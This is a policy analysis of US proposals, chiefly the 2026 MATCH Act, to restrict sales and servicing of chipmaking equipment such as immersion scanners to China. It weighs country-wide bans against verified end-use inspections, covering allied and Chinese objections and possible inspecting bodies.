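In February 2026, four Republicans and four Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to the secretaries of state and commerce that once equipment crosses into China, the US government has "extremely limited ability" to enforce limits on who uses it and for what (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter*, 2026). American officials need the Chinese authorities' permission to visit a site and may wait weeks or months for it, and Chinese security personnel escort them. The eight members therefore asked for country-wide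 restrictions on all equipment that China cannot build itself.

The members complain about access, and letting inspectors visit quickly and without an escort would resolve much of that complaint. But they also wrote that each critical tool entering China is "a permanent loss of American leverage", and better inspections would not address that objection.

McGuire told Congress that country-wide controls are fairly easy to run and leave far fewer openings for diversion inside China than controls on named companies. He noted that several unlisted fabs in Huawei's network are across the street from listed ones. Under a country-wide ban, officials would not need to know which fab a machine was in.

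The American Enterprise Institute wants regulators to look at what a machine can do instead of relying on the buyer's declared use. Regulators would set limits on measurable features such as the light's wavelength, the lens aperture and how accurately the scanner aligns one layer with the next. Officials could check these in the Netherlands before the machine left, and would not have to prove what the exporter knew about the buyer's plans.

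A limit on features works only if the machine stays within it after delivery, however. The House members cited a Financial Times report that China is upgrading imported tools, probably beyond the export thresholds. Makers can also sell any machine that falls below a limit. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar urges US engagement with the Netherlands to close export control loopholes* (2026) reports that in April 2026 John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, objected to ASML's plan to start shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year. A ban on all immersion scanners would avoid arguments over thresholds.

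Some supporters of a ban also want to hold back China's production of ordinary chips. McGuire recommends blocking all equipment that can process 300-millimeter wafers, partly because China's share of the world's older chips could rise from 34 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2027. Inspections could not achieve that aim, because a fab making car chips would be making what it had declared. Verification can therefore replace a ban only for supporters who mainly worry about advanced chips.

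### The MATCH Act

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican who signed the February letter, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House on April 2, 2026. The bill would give the Commerce and State Departments 60 days to list every type of chipmaking machine that China does not produce in large numbers and at a quality close to the market leader's. Immersion scanners would go on the list whatever their performance. A test based on what China can produce is much easier to apply than one based on how machines are used, because officials can study Chinese toolmakers' abilities without entering a fab.

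Washington could extend the 150-day deadline for allies once, by up to 90 days. It would then claim authority over an ally's machines if they contained any controlled American content. The law would expire after five years.

Toolmakers and allied governments objected, and Baumgartner offered a narrower version two weeks later. The changes come from Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026):

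| | Bill of April 2 | Narrower draft |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | Country-wide ban | Country-wide ban |
| Cryogenic etch tools, which carve deep holes at very low temperatures | Country-wide ban | No country-wide ban |
| Foreign companies' sales to advanced fabs | Ban covering a long list of companies and their partners | Ban covering fabs of SMIC and two memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, that already cannot buy American tools |
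| Servicing at covered fabs | License required, and officials would refuse it | License required, with no policy of refusal |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text of the MATCH Act on April 22 by 36 votes to 8 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the House and Senate versions are the same in substance, but the Senate's puts more weight on incentives for allies.

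IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on December 8 that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the act too broad and thought it might miss this year's defense bill if Congress could not amend it in time. He still expected enough support to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was on his way to Washington for two days of talks about the act. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) reported that he had told parliament in late November that tying the act to the defense bill made its passage much more likely, and that his priority was to separate the two.

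### What a ban would leave unchecked

The MATCH Act would create a yearly list of restricted fabs and types of equipment, but the April 2 text does not provide for inspections or a register of individual machines. It uses the word "verifiable" only to describe steps that governments take to tighten their rules.

Chinese fabs already own about 350 immersion scanners, roughly four years of purchases at the 2024 rate. A ban would stop the fleet from growing, but an owner could still move a scanner, share it with a nearby advanced fab or use it to make chips with finer features. The April text would make many such transfers illegal but would add no new way to detect them.

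Supporters expect the older machines to wear out instead. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that ending service could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk is less confident, because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers for China locally, and those people could go on repairing the same machines for a new employer. Parts would be a bigger problem, because a scanner's laser has to be replaced when it wears out, and it is unclear whether suppliers such as Japan's Gigaphoton could still deliver new ones. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might fill some of the gap.

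The ban would also raise the price a Chinese chipmaker would pay for a scanner in another country. Japanese lathes kept reaching Russian arms factories through Chinese dealers, and a used immersion scanner could reach China in a similar way through a broker in Southeast Asia. Officials would then need to track scanners outside China, where host governments are more likely to let them in.

The April text of the ban would exempt existing fabs in China that companies based elsewhere own and run, which would probably cover Samsung's and SK hynix's memory fabs. Scanners in those fabs could still be diverted, and the exemption is useful only if somebody checks that the fabs have not changed owners.

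### Selling on condition of checks

Bill Huizenga signed the February letter and co-sponsored the MATCH Act, but he also sponsors the Chip Security Act, which would let exports of AI chips continue if the chips carried a way to verify their location. These positions are compatible because Washington wants to sell AI chips to companies in Malaysia or the Gulf while keeping them out of China. A device that shows which country a chip is in addresses most of that concern. It would do less to address concerns about the scanners, which are going to China itself.

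The idea of selling on conditions is further developed for chips than for chipmaking equipment, but even there the details matter. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the committee's text lists "periodic" audits as one option, and that an audit on a predictable date gives the owner time to move incriminating goods. Rehman has no legal training, but this follows from the plain wording.

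No government seems to have publicly proposed a complete bargain of this kind for scanners, but parts of it exist. BIS's License Exception RFF lets some listed fabs buy ordinary equipment if the exporter reports on its use, and Japan eases licensing for machine tools that lock when moved. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that continuing to service Chinese scanners keeps them under some control, though he has not offered to share what the engineers see with a government.

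The European governments opposing the MATCH Act have mostly argued about who should decide on export controls. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and objected to its reach beyond American territory, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterward that European controls were effective and that there was no leakage, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

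Nobody outside the companies and governments involved can test that last claim. Dutch inspections could support it while leaving the decisions in The Hague. The April text might allow this, because an ally could satisfy it with other controls that have "the same practical effect" as a country-wide ban. An American official could reply that letting scanners through under inspection does not have the same effect as refusing them.

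There is also the precedent of 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would cause such a break, because negotiations have gone on for years and Europe saw the pipeline as vital to its security, whereas selling scanners is mainly a commercial interest. But this may underestimate Dutch resistance, since the Dutch describe control over their export decisions as a matter of national security in its own right.

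### What the companies stand to lose

The MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Bank of America's estimate comes to a similar €6.6 billion to €7 billion a year, based on the company's third-quarter revenue. A servicing ban would also in effect force ASML to break its contracts, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*. Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's lenses, warned that the American measures would burden European companies disproportionately and could disrupt supply chains.

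American toolmakers complain that Dutch and Japanese rivals still sell and repair equipment at the advanced fabs that American companies had to leave. They would gain from a rule that applied equally to all toolmakers, although the industry as a whole opposed the wider bans in the first draft.

Inspections would cost far less than lost sales. At the IAEA's average of a little over €100,000 a site, checking 50 fabs would cost about €5 million a year, less than a thousandth of the revenue ASML could lose. Even if chip inspections cost ten times as much, ASML would be better off paying for them than losing the market.

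Trade associations have nevertheless resisted technical conditions on sales, such as tracking for AI chips and locks for Japanese lathes. For scanners, protecting the makers' secrets is a better reason for caution than the price of the device. A government that checked signed reports itself would need ASML's list of approved software and parts for every version of the machine, and the company would presumably rather give that list to the Dutch authorities than to BIS.

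Companies also fear that conditions will send buyers to Chinese suppliers. The risk depends on the machine. Chinese toolmakers had 14 percent of their home market in 2023, and McGuire estimates that a fab using only Chinese equipment could make chips no finer than about 90 nanometers. But ChinaTalk judges Chinese etch and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, so a buyer who disliked an inspection clause on an American etch tool could often buy a Chinese tool instead. For scanners, the buyer could turn only to Nikon, and Japan could close off that option by imposing the same terms.

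That may change. According to the American Enterprise Institute, SMIC has been testing a reportedly Chinese-made immersion scanner on 7-nanometer chips, though the machine was designed for 28-nanometer ones. Conditions on sales give Chinese engineers a reason to develop their own equipment faster, but an outright ban gives them a stronger one.

### What China objects to

Chinese officials oppose the restrictions that inspectors would enforce. In comments on the MATCH Act reported by Reuters, Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, accused the United States of using pretexts to "coerce other countries into joining its technological blockade against China". Beijing would see admitting inspectors as helping to enforce that blockade.

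Chinese law gives the government several ways to stop a fab from cooperating, in addition to the commerce ministry's 2007 order on foreign visits:

| Law | What it restricts | How it could affect checks on scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law (2021) | Giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval | A fab might need approval to send BIS production records or a machine's signed report |
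| Export Control Law (2020) | Giving foreigners export-control information that could endanger national security | A fab could break the law by answering an inspector's questions |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Helping to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies | A fab that promised not to work with SMIC or Huawei could face a lawsuit in China |

None of these laws forbids inspections that the Chinese government has approved, but a chipmaker that wanted to prove its honesty could not agree to an inspection without that approval.

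China accepts the principle of end-use checks when it is the exporter. Its Export Control Law lets officials verify who uses controlled Chinese goods abroad and for what, and foreign users must promise not to change the use or pass the goods on without permission. A Chinese negotiator could therefore hardly call such checks improper in principle, but could still insist that they be reciprocal.

Remote reporting worries Chinese authorities at least as much as visits do. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls to add tracking to exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down.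 Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote switches.

The summons was a response to a tracking bill that Congress had not yet passed. The regulator also treated locating a chip and disabling it as one problem, while American supporters of location checks try hard to keep the two separate. A scanner that sent reports to a foreign government would raise the same suspicion, even if the fab could read every report before sending it.

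The parallel with the H20 is limited, because Chinese companies could replace that chip with Huawei's, with some loss of performance. They have no comparable replacement for ASML's scanners, and they kept buying them after Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could disable its EUV machines remotely. Buyers may accept terms they dislike, but only while they depend on the supplier.

A scanner that needed regular remote permission to run would appeal to Washington because it would preserve the leverage that the House members fear losing once a machine is delivered. It would alarm Beijing because it would put part of a Chinese production line under foreign control. Reports alone would alarm Beijing less, but they would not give Washington that leverage.

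### Who would inspect

No existing organization has both the right to enter Chinese fabs and a list of the machines inside them.

| Possible inspector | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Has an understanding with China on visits, dating from 2004 | Most scanners are Dutch, and China sees BIS as an adversary |
| Dutch and Japanese authorities | License most scanners, and can get serial numbers from the makers | Have no hold over machines that shipped without a license, and would need China's consent |
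| Engineers from ASML and Nikon | Customers already invite them in | Their employers want the next order |
| An international body | Could apply the same rules to every member | Does not exist yet |

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that has coordinated export controls on weapons and dual-use goods since 1996, is poorly placed to run such checks. Its members, which include the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, agree on a list of sensitive items and exchange information about sales and refusals, but each government decides for itself what to license. The group has a small secretariat in Vienna and no inspectors. It works by consensus and Russia is a member, which is one reason the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached their 2023 agreement on scanners separately. China is not a member, so even if Wassenaar had inspectors, they would have no right to enter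 a Chinese fab.

The Dutch and Japanese governments could write a right of inspection into each new license, pool their lists of serial numbers and send joint teams, all without a new organization. China might admit a Dutch engineer more readily than an American export control officer. That willingness would not last if the Dutch passed everything they learned to Washington and BIS used it to choose the next companies to restrict. Inspectors have damaged their own standing this way before. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used the work of UNSCOM, the UN commission in Iraq, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

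A draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group, would create an international body with much wider powers. The body would monitor the fabs that make AI chips, and members could not sell or transfer the machines for making those chips unless it had approved and tracked the transaction. The group wants to stop anyone, including American companies, from building AI far more capable than humans before people know how to control it. Inspectors would therefore go to fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States as well as China. Washington would have to accept much more than it does under the present controls, but China could join without accepting checks that apply only to it.

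### What an importing country would want

Countries accepted nuclear inspections as part of a treaty that recognized their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention is perhaps a closer model, because its inspectors visit ordinary commercial plants. China has been a member since 1997 and admits the inspectors. All members accept the same duties, and the convention has rules to protect companies' confidential information. Members may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside the convention, so a government that refuses inspection loses part of its supply.

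Export controls have also produced at least one bargain of this type. From 1949 to 1994, COCOM, a Western committee, coordinated restrictions on sales to communist countries. In 1990 it offered Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia easier access to Western technology if they set up safeguards against diversion, and in 1992 it took Hungary off its list of restricted destinations. Those governments were leaving the Soviet bloc and wanted to join the West, whereas China's government wants to stop depending on the West.

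An agreement on scanners would have to promise China a dependable supply of machines, parts and service for every fab that passed inspection. It would also need to rule out remote shutdown and limit what governments could do with the inspectors' findings. Washington would struggle to make the promise of supply credible. SMIC was once a validated end user and is now on the Entity List. American rules on chipmaking equipment changed in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and a fab that admitted inspectors could still lose its supplies at the next revision.

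The offer also loses value over time. ASML's chief executive said in late 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years from matching the company's most advanced machines, but a usable Chinese immersion scanner would be enough to weaken the suppliers' position. If Congress bans sales and servicing first, the suppliers could still offer to lift the ban in return for inspections, but by then Chinese fabs would have had to learn to manage without new machines or servicing.
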